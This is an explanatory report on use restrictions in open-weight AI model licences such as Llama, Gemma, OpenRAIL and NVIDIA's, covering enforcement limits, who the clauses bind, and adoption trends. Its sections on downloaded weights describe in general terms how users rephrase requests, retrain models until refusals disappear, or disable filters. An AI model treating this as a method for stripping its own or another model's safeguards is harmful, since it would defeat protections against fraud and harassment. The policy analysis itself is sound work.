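# Use restrictions on open-weight AI models that the developer cannot enforce

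## What does a developer lose control of when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Some developers publish such models under a licence that prohibits certain uses, such as harassment or weapons development. A company that offers its model only over the internet can enforce such rules by monitoring what its customers do and closing accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people run the model on their own machines.

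### Weights, hosting and licences

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that weights need separate software to carry out the arithmetic. Programmers can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, so in practice whoever has the weights has the model.

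A developer can keep a model's weights to itself and let people use the model through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Users of these hosted models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive answers but not the weights. A developer can instead publish the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses "open-weight" for most of them because their developers withhold the training code and data. It does not count Llama as open source, partly because of the conditions in Meta's licence.

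A developer uses a licence to grant permission to use, change and pass on its model. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows use for any purpose and requires little beyond keeping the notices. Other licences restrict use, often by incorporating a separate list of forbidden uses called an acceptable use policy. Hosted services also have such policies, tied to their terms of service. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman looked at the policies of 30 developers in 2024, 12 of whom published the weights of their main models.

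Developers also train their models to behave in certain ways by default, including refusing some requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too.

### A batch of phishing emails on a hosted service

Suppose a customer of a hosted service asks for two hundred phishing emails, which are messages meant to trick people into giving up their passwords. The emails should look like notices from a bank and link to a copy of its login page.

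Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, prohibits phishing by name, along with websites that mimic legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Neither rule by itself stops a phishing email, but honest customers can learn from them what is prohibited, and each gives the company grounds to act later.

The model may also refuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's policy staff work with the people who train the model so that it learns to recognise and decline attempts to create fraudulent content. The model is likely to refuse a customer who openly states a fraudulent purpose. But it may well write a courteous notice about a locked account, like those banks send every day, because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, a phishing email can look identical to a harmless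 one. The harm depends on who sends the message and where the link goes, and the model may have no information about either.

During a conversation, other models, which Anthropic calls classifiers, check for particular kinds of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer away from it, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer.

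For some kinds of use, Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for abuse that shows only across many exchanges. Its investigators also compare unusual spikes in activity with an account's normal pattern. The company can then warn the customer, slow or limit the account, or close it. It also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, because otherwise a determined scammer could get around a ban with little more than a new email address.

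In February 2026, for example, OpenAI closed accounts linked to romance scammers and influence operations, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously the work of non-native speakers. Refusals had not stopped these people. OpenAI stopped them by scrutinizing their accounts, but only after the model had written some of the messages they wanted.

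That evidence comes from the company itself and covers only the people it caught. Outsiders know little about how often each step works. Klyman reports that when Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023, only three disclosed how they enforced their acceptable use policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

### The same request on downloaded weights

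Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. They may not need special equipment, since the smaller Llama models typically run on the chips in personal computers and phones, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Writing a plausible fake email from a bank doesn't require the largest open-weight models, which need powerful hardware and expertise to run.

A developer's rule against phishing may still apply after it publishes a model's weights. If the developer chose a licence with use restrictions, phishing is probably still a breach, and users have still been told that it is prohibited. A permissive licence has no such restriction, though fraud is a crime whatever the licence.

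The model may still refuse a request, because the effects of its training are stored in the weights. But the user can now rephrase the request fifty times without anyone noticing. A user with some skill can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and a user with none can download a version that somebody else has already altered.

The classifiers that protect a hosted model are not included with its weights, so users who want them must install their own. When OpenAI published weights in 2025, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss model card* that developers and businesses would in some contexts have to add safeguards themselves to match the protections of its hosted products. A scammer has no reason to do so. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI,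 that such filters still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors when users choose to install them, even though anyone with the weights can trivially switch them off.

The developer loses all ability to review user accounts. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model, or what the model produces, unless they send it to Meta or publish it. OpenAI likewise tells users of its open-weight models that it cannot see data on machines they control, and it invites anyone who finds content that breaks its policies to report it. These reports are a weak substitute for account review in the case of phishing, because nothing in the email shows the victim which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Tse and colleagues describe this as a loss of visibility, which leaves developers unable to detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

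Many legitimate users want a model that the developer cannot monitor. Someone with confidential records may choose an open-weight model because the data stay on their own computers, whereas a company that monitors a hosted service may examine private material. The same privacy protects scammers, and the developer cannot remove it only for them.

Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company that runs the weights for them. This host may have its own terms and accounts, but the host controls those accounts, not the developer, and a user who dislikes the host's rules can run the model elsewhere.

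### Why the developer cannot take it back

A company that keeps its weights private can publish them later, but once it has, it cannot make them private again. Sites such as Hugging Face, which host models for download, can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere.

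The developer also can't make users adopt corrections. If a hosted provider learns that a certain phrasing gets its model to write phishing emails, it can change the classifier or the model for every customer. A developer of open weights can only publish an improved model and hope that people switch. Honest users might, if the new version is better or the old one puts them at risk. Users who exploit the gap have every reason to keep the old files, which still work. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that after release it would be unable to add mitigations "or to revoke access" if determined attackers trained the refusals away.

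This loss of control may not matter much for a model that can do little harm, but it matters more as capabilities grow. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that open-weight release of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as shared between countries because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

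A developer therefore has to exercise control before it releases the weights. In 2026, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The company could still have stopped the rollout at either of the first two stages.

### Licence, usage policy and model specification

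Arguments about open-weight models often confuse three kinds of document, and similar names add to the confusion. Anthropic notes that people also call its Usage Policy an "Acceptable Use Policy", which is the title of Meta's list of forbidden uses for Llama. Many of the prohibitions overlap, but Anthropic's policy applies to a service, while Meta's is part of a licence.

The licence sets out what a person may do with a copy of the model. Someone who breaks it may have breached a contract or infringed a copyright, but the developer would have to go to court for any remedy. A company that hosts a model can enforce its usage policy without a court, by closing a customer's account on suspicion of a violation. The customer's first recourse is to appeal to the company, as OpenAI allows.

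A model specification describes how the model should behave and places no duties on the user. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Both companies use these texts in training. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its spec covers the model and not the whole product, with monitoring and policy enforcement as separate layers, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec. When a developer publishes weights, users get the behaviour that training actually produced, which may differ from what the specification describes.

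Use restrictions are easy to confuse with the rules a model is trained to follow, because developers draw on one when they write or apply the other. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 lists risks that the company tried to reduce through training, and Klyman observes that they correspond closely to the prohibitions in the licence. But the two don't always match. Many developers train their models to be polite, yet none of them forbids users to produce rude text. Henderson and Lemley also found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice, although their providers' terms said the models should not be used for professional advice. A reader therefore cannot infer from a ban in the terms that the model will refuse, or from a refusal that the request broke the terms.

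Once the weights are published, the person with the phishing emails is restrained by at most a licence clause and the model's tendency to refuse. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, so they don't count the licence clause as a mitigation. Whether they are right depends on whether use restrictions deter any misuse when the developer cannot see a breach or close an account. If the restrictions deter little, it also depends on whether prevention rests entirely on how the model was trained to behave.

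## What do the licence clauses forbid, and whom do they claim to bind?

Meta splits its rules for Llama between a licence and a separate acceptable use policy. A clause in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires users to obey the law and follow the policy, and makes the policy part of the licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same clause.

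A person agrees to the Llama licence by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the Llama materials. Someone who accepts on behalf of an employer binds the employer.

The licence comes with the weights, but it only links to the policy. The licence file that Meta packaged with Llama 3.2 on Hugging Face gives one address for the policy, and Meta's website now gives another. Each policy also gives an address for its "most recent copy", so Meta evidently expects to revise it. ConductAtlas, a website that annotates companies' terms, argues that Meta can change the rules by editing the linked page, and notes that the licence provides no way of notifying users when it does.

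### What Meta forbids

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* puts the forbidden uses into four groups:

- breaking the law or violating other people's rights, which covers terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, discrimination in hiring or lending, malware, and practising law or medicine without a licence
- activities that risk death or injury, such as warfare, weapons development, illegal drugs, self-harm and the operation of critical infrastructure
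- deception, including fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work
- failing to tell end users about the known dangers of an AI system

Some of these rules apply even to people who mean no harm. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's power grid. The policy forbids this even if the government has certified the company to run such infrastructure. The group of prohibitions on deception begins with the word "intentionally", but Meta's definition of disinformation includes inaccurate information that misleads people even if nobody intended it to. Researchers, government agencies and others whose planned uses are prohibited can ask Meta for permission, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

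Meta had lengthened the list by the time it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024. The *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits deliberate steps to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" and forbids unlocking functions that Meta has disabled. It also names the American laws against biological and chemical weapons, and adds a fifth group, on interacting with other tools designed to produce unlawful content. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) keeps all these additions.

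The clause on safety measures is oddly drafted. Like every item on the list, it completes a sentence that starts with a promise not to "use" the model for certain things. Read literally, it prohibits using Llama to remove safety measures, which isn't quite the same as removing them from Llama. The licence lists using and modifying the model as separate rights, so someone who had trained away the refusals could argue that they had modified the model, not used it. Meta probably meant to cover such retraining, because a downloaded model has few safety measures apart from its trained refusals, and the clause would cover little if it left them out.

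In the same opening sentence, users promise not to "allow others to use" the model in forbidden ways. A company that runs a chat service on Llama and knowingly keeps fraudsters as customers would clearly break this promise. It is less clear what someone who posts a copy online for strangers to download must do to keep it. Meta doesn't define "allow", and neither the licence nor the policy requires anyone to monitor the people they give the model to.

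The Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 policies end with a restriction based on location rather than conduct. For multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, Meta withholds the licence from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. They may still use finished products that others have built on these models. According to Meta, an EU resident who works for a non-EU company may use the multimodal models for work but not for private purposes. Meta could check this condition before letting someone download the weights. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the model pages on Hugging Face blocked downloads in the EU when Llama 3.2 came out.

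If a user breaches any term, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them. Meta first has to learn of the breach and decide to act, and the licence gives it no way to confirm that the user has deleted the materials. Meta relies partly on the public to learn of breaches, and each policy asks readers to report violations and unlicensed uses to an email inbox named LlamaUseReport. The policies give separate channels for reporting risky outputs and software bugs.

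### Gemma before version 4

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to the models before Gemma 4, which has a different licence. Section 3.2 prohibits any use that breaks the law or appears on a separate list of prohibited uses. Like Meta, Google makes its list part of the agreement by reference.

Much of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) overlaps with Meta's policy, including the bans on harassment, malware, defamation and unlicensed professional practice. Google also bans phishing by name and automated decisions in areas such as employment and insurance. It bans sexually explicit content unless the content serves a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose, while Meta has no general ban on explicit content for adults.

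Google's policy says users may not try to "override or circumvent safety filters" or intentionally drive the model to act against the policy. The second ban seems to cover a person who gets a forbidden answer through clever wording, without changing the weights. As with Llama, users may not "allow others" to do what the policy forbids, and the main terms also bar users from encouraging or permitting anyone to violate those terms.

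Google says at the start of the policy that it may update the list from time to time. A use that was allowed when someone downloaded Gemma in 2024 could therefore be forbidden later, even if they still run the same copy. Willison (2024), in *21st February 2024*, noted that the original terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma, and objected that people run their own models partly to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. Google has since removed that requirement.

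Google sets more detailed requirements than Meta for passing on a model. Anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs the model and tell later users that the restrictions apply. They must also supply a copy of Google's terms, include a standard notice and mark any files they have changed. Hosting the model for others counts as distribution. Meta requires distributors to include a copy of its licence and certain notices, but doesn't require them to write the restrictions into their own agreements.

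Google's definition of a derivative is also broad. It includes modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. The restrictions would apply to a model trained this way even if it contained none of Gemma's weights. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, so these terms don't bind the readers of an essay written with Gemma.

### Can Google restrict a copy on a private machine?

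Section 3.2 ends by giving Google the right, to the extent that the law permits, to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes violates the agreement. Few people would expect such a right in a licence for files they have already downloaded. BigScience, a research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, had put nearly the same phrase in that model's licence in 2022.

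Google can easily restrict use on its own servers, where it also has other terms. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which rules applied to projects that used Gemma through Google's API. The person who replied cited Google's service terms, because Dawid_M had not downloaded the weights.

A private copy is different, because a file of weights has no connection to Google. BigCode, the project behind the StarCoder programming models, reserved the same right in its licence. It has explained that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting its use, but that access keys can be revoked if someone hosts the model behind an API.

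Google could distribute software that needs its permission to run the model, but users could run the weights with other software. It could ask a cloud company to cut off a user, but that would not affect copies at home. The words "or otherwise" might cover only a letter telling the user to stop. The clause gives Google no means of restricting a private copy, so it seems to amount to the user agreeing in advance that Google may do so if it ever can.

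In the general version of its licence, BigScience also reserved the right to update the model electronically and to modify its output, though it could do neither when the model was stored on someone else's disk. BigCode dropped both claims and kept only the right to restrict use.

### OpenRAIL and NVIDIA

BigScience's licence for BLOOM gave rise to the Open Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL). BigScience (2022) adapted the text so that developers could use it for any model. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, the later version for the image generator Stable Diffusion dropped BigScience's requirement to disclose that published content was machine-generated and its ban on impersonation without consent.

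BigScience's licence lists its 13 use restrictions in an attachment, so recipients can read them without following a link, and the developer can't revise them by editing a web page. The prohibited uses include harassment, discrimination, medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. None of the restrictions prohibits removing a model's safeguards.

BigScience requires distributors to include its restrictions as "an enforceable provision" of any further agreement, in much the same words that Google later used. BigCode lets distributors reword the restrictions as long as the new version serves the same purpose. BigScience also tells each distributor to "require" its users to comply. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that a duty to make restrictions enforceable is not a duty to enforce them. The licence text also doesn't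 settle who may enforce them, and Mitchell could argue either way on whether "require" means threatening or suing violators. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to the discretion of the developer that adopts the licence.

BigScience grants its copyright licence irrevocably, subject to the other terms, and includes no general termination clause like Meta's and Google's. BigCode's later version omits the word "irrevocable" and makes compliance with the restrictions a condition of the licence.

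NVIDIA's Open Model License links to the company's *Trustworthy AI* terms, which forbid only uses that are already against the law, such as illegal surveillance. The licence is much stricter about changes to the model. The version last modified in October 2025 automatically ends a user's rights if they disable or weaken a safety guardrail without putting in a "substantially similar" one that suits the intended use. An earlier version made no exception for replacements.

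That clause remains in NVIDIA's Open Model License. The similarly named Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, contains neither the guardrail clause nor the ethics terms, so a user has to check which of the two licences came with a particular model.

### What a breach depends on

The clauses differ in what someone would need to know to recognise a breach. Some concern the content the model produces, while others concern the user's purpose, identity or location, or what the user has done to the model. The table gives examples of each.

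| A breach depends on | Llama 4 | Gemma before 4 | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | NVIDIA Open Model License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content produced | Defamatory statements; malicious code | Sexually explicit content; content that promotes hatred | Personal information that can be used to harm someone | Nothing beyond what the law forbids |
| User's purpose | Fraud; warfare; running critical infrastructure | Phishing; automated decisions about employment | Medical advice; predicting crime | Illegal surveillance or harassment |
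| User's identity or location | People and companies based in the EU, for multimodal models | Professionals without a required licence | None listed | People and places under sanctions |
| Changes to the model | Removing safety measures | Circumventing safety filters | None listed | Removing a guardrail without a similar replacement |

Whether a clause about content forbids a use can depend on the request, though these clauses look the easiest to apply because a reader can often recognise explicit material without knowing who asked for it. Klyman, who also separates limits on content from limits on end use, notes that content bans generally apply to people who ask a model to generate the banned material. The same people are usually allowed to show the model a hateful message and ask how toxic it is.

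A user's purpose is harder for an outsider to establish, as with the phishing emails. The Burlington electric company could ask Llama the same questions about voltage as an engineering student, but only the company would be breaching the licence.

Small changes in wording can make a clause depend on a use's purpose instead of its effects. BigScience's licence prohibits uses that are meant to discriminate or that have that effect. BigCode kept the ban only for uses meant to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on medical advice to advice intended as a substitute for a professional's.

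Identity and location are the only conditions a developer can realistically check before the download, as Meta did for the EU, but they are weak indicators of harm. A hospital in Lyon is not allowed to run the multimodal version of Llama 4 itself, however careful it is. Some clauses combine identity with purpose. For example, whether legal advice breaks the rule against unlicensed practice depends on who gives it and where.

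A change to the model can leave evidence others can examine. If someone uploads a version of Llama that no longer refuses anything, anyone can download it and check. But the clause applies before any harm occurs, and it can cover a researcher who removes refusals to study them as well as a person who wants help with a crime. NVIDIA's exception for a replacement guardrail helps a company that prefers its own filter, but not a researcher who needs the model without one.

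### A, B and C

Whom the clauses bind is harder to determine once a model has passed through several hands. Suppose A downloads Llama 4 from Meta, accepts the licence and gives a copy to B. B fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) and uploads the result without the licence. C downloads B's model and uses it to write hundreds of threatening messages to a former colleague.

Because A has distributed Llama, A must give B a copy of Meta's licence and the standard copyright notice. A must also display "Built with Llama" somewhere suitable, such as a related web page. A's own use has to follow the policy, but A needn't ask what B intends to do. A promised not to "allow others" to harass people with Llama, but in the ordinary sense of "allow", A hardly allowed something that A didn't know about and couldn't have stopped.

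The same terms bind B, whether or not A passed them on, because under the licence, using or distributing Llama counts as agreeing to it. B owns its fine-tuning changes, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. When B uploaded the model, it should have included the licence and the notice, displayed "Built with Llama", and given the model a name starting with "Llama". Leaving out the licence is a breach even if the model is harmless. If B trained away the refusals on purpose, Meta could also cite the clause on safety measures.

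Under the licence, B must also protect Meta against third-party claims that arise from B's use or distribution of Llama. If C's former colleague sued Meta over the messages, Meta might try to recover its costs from B.

C has never seen the licence, but its terms are written to bind C anyway. B's model contains parts of Llama, and by using them C has supposedly agreed to all the terms, including the ban on "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying". Klyman found explicit bans of this kind in 26 of 30 developers' policies. Meta could terminate C's licence, and C would then have to delete the model. Whether a court would hold C to terms that C never saw is a separate question.

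If A had started with an older Gemma model, B would have needed to include Google's restrictions in an agreement with the people who downloaded the model, and to tell them the restrictions applied. Google's terms would also claim to bind C directly, because they cover anyone who uses a derivative and apply to Gemma wherever a person got it.

The two licences differ further if B trains a separate model on the original's outputs instead of modifying its weights. Under Google's definition, that model is still a derivative if B meant it to perform like Gemma, so the use restrictions apply to C. For Llama 4, Meta requires the new model's name to start with "Llama" but acknowledges that the model may not contain Llama. If it doesn't, C would not be using any Llama materials, and the ban on harassment would not obviously apply to C.

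NVIDIA's older licence would prohibit C's messages only if they were illegal, as threats often are. It also requires distributors to give a copy of the licence to anyone who receives "the Model", but this requirement doesn't clearly apply to a modified version like B's.

Mitchell considers nearly the same chain under OpenRAIL, with himself as the target of the harassment. He doesn't know whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company in the middle for failing to enforce the terms. He suggests that a stronger licence could require the party in the middle to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developer, and could state plainly that people harmed by a violation may enforce the restrictions themselves.

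None of the four licences expressly gives C's former colleague that right. The colleague could report the messages to Meta's inbox, but, as with a phishing email, Meta couldn't tell from them which model had written them. It would also have to find out who C was.

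## How common are these clauses, and why have some developers dropped them?

Advocates first proposed use restrictions in AI licences in 2018, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), and by January 2024 about a quarter of the licensed models on Hugging Face had them. In 2025 the share was roughly half that. Google and Meta had helped to spread the clauses, but in 2026 both released new models under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

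### How the idea spread

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), first circulated as a draft in 2020, makes the case for such licences. Conferences expect computer scientists to share their code and models, but people who release a model can't predict what others will use it for. Nearly the same model design can detect cancer in a mammogram or identify a person from a photograph, depending on the images used to train it.

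Developers worried about misuse had few options. Ethical guidelines were easy to publish, but nobody could enforce them, and legislators moved slowly. OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text, but this also kept the model from researchers with good reasons to study it.

Contractor and colleagues proposed licensing as a less drastic choice. Software companies already limited some customers to internal use or to particular countries, and an AI developer could prohibit harmful uses in the same way. They warned that the developer would have to enforce the terms itself, through a lawsuit or arbitration, and should first consider how it would detect violations. They also valued a licence as a signal that the developer takes its ethical responsibilities seriously. It can serve this purpose even if the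 developer never sues anyone.

BLOOM and Stable Diffusion were released with use restrictions in 2022, followed by Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, Google's Gemma in 2024, and DeepSeek's V2 and V3. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences prohibit unethical use.

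For their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about what others would do with it. One, who worked on robots, wanted a clause against destroying people or property, which existing licences lacked. Another said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team couldn't afford to write its own terms. The interviews don't show how common these worries were among developers, because there were only four interviewees and all had chosen use restrictions, but they help explain why so many developers reused BigScience's text.

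### How many models have use restrictions?

In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 repositories (folders that usually hold the files for one model) with a licence on Hugging Face. Of these, 41,700, or 24.0%, had a Responsible AI License, the family that includes BigScience's. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1%. Adding the 3,566 repositories under Llama 2's licence, which the researchers counted separately, would bring the share with use restrictions to 26.0%.

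Many of the people who published these repositories did not choose the restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of model under a Responsible AI License, and the researchers attribute this to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions. The restricted models were less prominent in downloads, ranking fourth behind models under Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

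For the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues examined 1,704,180 models on the same site, of which almost 650,000 had licences. They report that 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences (Apache, MIT and two similar families). These must be percentages of the licensed models, because 61.5% of all the models would be more than a million. About 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, less than 5% of all those examined, and about 400,000 had open-source licences.

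| Date | Repositories with a Responsible AI License | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

McDuff and colleagues describe the result as "increasing adoption". That is true of the number of models, which nearly doubled after January 2024, but the share fell by half because the number of licensed models almost quadrupled. The comparison is rough because in the 2025 paper they treat the Llama and Gemma licences as part of the same family, which they had not done with Llama 2 in the earlier count. If the 12.1% includes those licences, the comparison should start from 26.0%, which makes the fall steeper. If it doesn't, more than 12.1% of licensed models had use restrictions in 2025.

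More than a million models had no licence listed. Some are probably modified copies of Llama or Gemma whose uploaders left the licence out, as B did in the earlier example. The original restrictions are written to cover those copies too.

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that generates licences with ten standard restrictions and up to 15 optional ones. Users made 308 licences in 14 months, about half of them for source code, and most often chose the research-only version. They seldom picked the optional clauses about injury and death, perhaps because they could not easily imagine a text generator causing either. The total is tiny beside the 400,000 models under open-source licences, though McDuff and colleagues see it as evidence of organic demand. Contractor and McDuff, who worked on both papers, belong to the RAIL Initiative. Their enthusiasm matters less for their counts of models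 on Hugging Face, which rest on public labels that anyone can check.

### Can a licence with use restrictions be open source?

The free software movement defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to pass it on, and to distribute modified versions. A licence that prohibits weapons development denies the first freedom, even if few people object to the ban. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, began work on a definition of open-source AI partly because use restrictions were spreading, according to McDuff and colleagues.

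OSI's definition keeps the four freedoms and also requires developers to release, among other things, the code for training and testing the model and, where possible, the training data. A developer who publishes only weights under Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what the model is used for, but still hasn't released open-source AI in OSI's sense. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that very few models meet the whole definition, so most of those in their 61.5% would fail it.

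McDuff and colleagues, who advocate responsible licensing, use the name RAIL to distinguish these licences from open-source ones. They want use restrictions to be optional for developers, and they accept that people are right to fear slower research and confusion about what is allowed.

Honest users bear much of that burden. A company that builds a product on Llama has to work out whether each planned use falls under one of Meta's prohibitions, as the Burlington electric company would. If it combines Llama with an older Gemma model, it has to check two lists. McDuff and colleagues propose standardising the clauses so that people can learn them once. Much of the wording already overlaps. For their 2024 paper, they sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds, and found that almost every licence restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal use.

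Their better argument is that a developer who fears misuse might respond to a ban on use restrictions by keeping the model private, which would give researchers even less freedom. This holds for developers who were unsure about releasing anything, but it is weaker for companies with business reasons to publish weights. Google and Meta both kept publishing weights after they dropped the restrictions.

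Some developers changed their licence terms before 2026. Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, moved from use restrictions to an open-source licence and then back. DeepSeek restricted the use of V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues think developers were struggling with uncertainty about clauses that nobody had standardised or tested in court.

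### Google and Meta switch to Apache 2.0

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and describes it as the first Gemma model under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). That licence grants copyright permission irrevocably, so Google can't later add a list of forbidden uses for people who already have the model.

Meta took longer to drop these clauses. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta kept its first Muse model proprietary when announcing it in April 2026, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the family would include open-source models. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that can run on a personal computer. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that this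 removed the Llama licence's acceptable use policy, conditions on redistribution, and threshold based on monthly users.

The new licences don't release anyone from the old ones. Meta still has the Llama 3.2 licence on its developer site, next to the pages for Muse. Someone who fine-tunes Gemma 3 must still pass Google's restrictions on to the next user, which Gemma 4 doesn't require.

A usage policy published alongside an Apache-licensed model is only advice unless users agree to it separately, for example when they download the weights or open an account with a host. Apache 2.0, unlike the Llama and older Gemma licences, has no clause that makes such a policy part of the agreement. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source licences and advises users to obey the law and take care with high-risk uses.

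Google doesn't mention the prohibited use policy in its announcement of Gemma 4. It tells developers that they can build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", which would be misleading if the old policy still bound them. Sources disagree about Muse Glimmer. Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, describes the permissions for Glimmer as subject to "its terms and usage policy", while Futurum Group considers the acceptable use policy gone. Baseten doesn't identify the policy or explain how it would bind someone who had accepted only Apache 2.0. Unless Meta asks for some further agreement, Futurum Group is more likely to be right.

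### Commercial terms for the largest models

Other developers have added commercial terms instead of use restrictions. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The license's main condition, quoted in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"* (Willison, 2026), applies to any business that sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above 20 million US dollars over any 12 consecutive months. Such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

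Moonshot had asked for much less with Kimi K2 a year earlier, when companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month only had to display the model's name in their product. The blog Interconnected calls K3's threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally without paying, and the term doesn't affect a scammer who runs it privately.

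Moonshot can also find much of the information it would need to enforce the term, because hosting companies advertise the models they sell. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Moonshot could compare such a list with its signed agreements, but it would have no similar list of people who use K3 to harass someone.

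The French company Mistral put a blunter restriction on Devstral 2, a programming model released in December 2025. The licence gives companies with monthly revenue above 20 million dollars no rights to the model, even to modified versions. Mistral released the smaller Devstral Small 2 the same day under Apache 2.0.

Meta has divided its own models in a similar way. On 15 October 2026, two months after Muse Glimmer, it published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some others must pay or negotiate. Meta gives no revenue threshold in the announcement. It also doesn't say there whether the licence forbids particular uses, so Muse Spark Open shouldn't be counted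 among the models without use restrictions.

According to the software company Mixpeek, users must pass a gate on Hugging Face before they can download the weights of Muse Spark Open. A gate lets a developer ask users to agree to its terms, so Meta could use it to impose a usage policy. When Meta discusses safety, it instead points to the additional safety training it gave the model because of the particular risks of open weights, and to its testing of the model against its own thresholds for release.

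A developer can use both kinds of term. According to ConductAtlas' *stability ai model license*, Stability AI requires companies with annual revenue above one million dollars to get a paid licence and also applies an acceptable use policy.

### Stated reasons and outside explanations

Google says it chose Apache 2.0 for autonomy, control and clarity, meaning that developers can modify Gemma 4 however they see fit, run it on their own machines, and rely on terms they already understand. Autonomy and clarity explain the change, because the old terms restricted what people could build and, until Google removed the requirement, required them to keep up with new versions. Control doesn't explain it, because people could already run older Gemma models privately.

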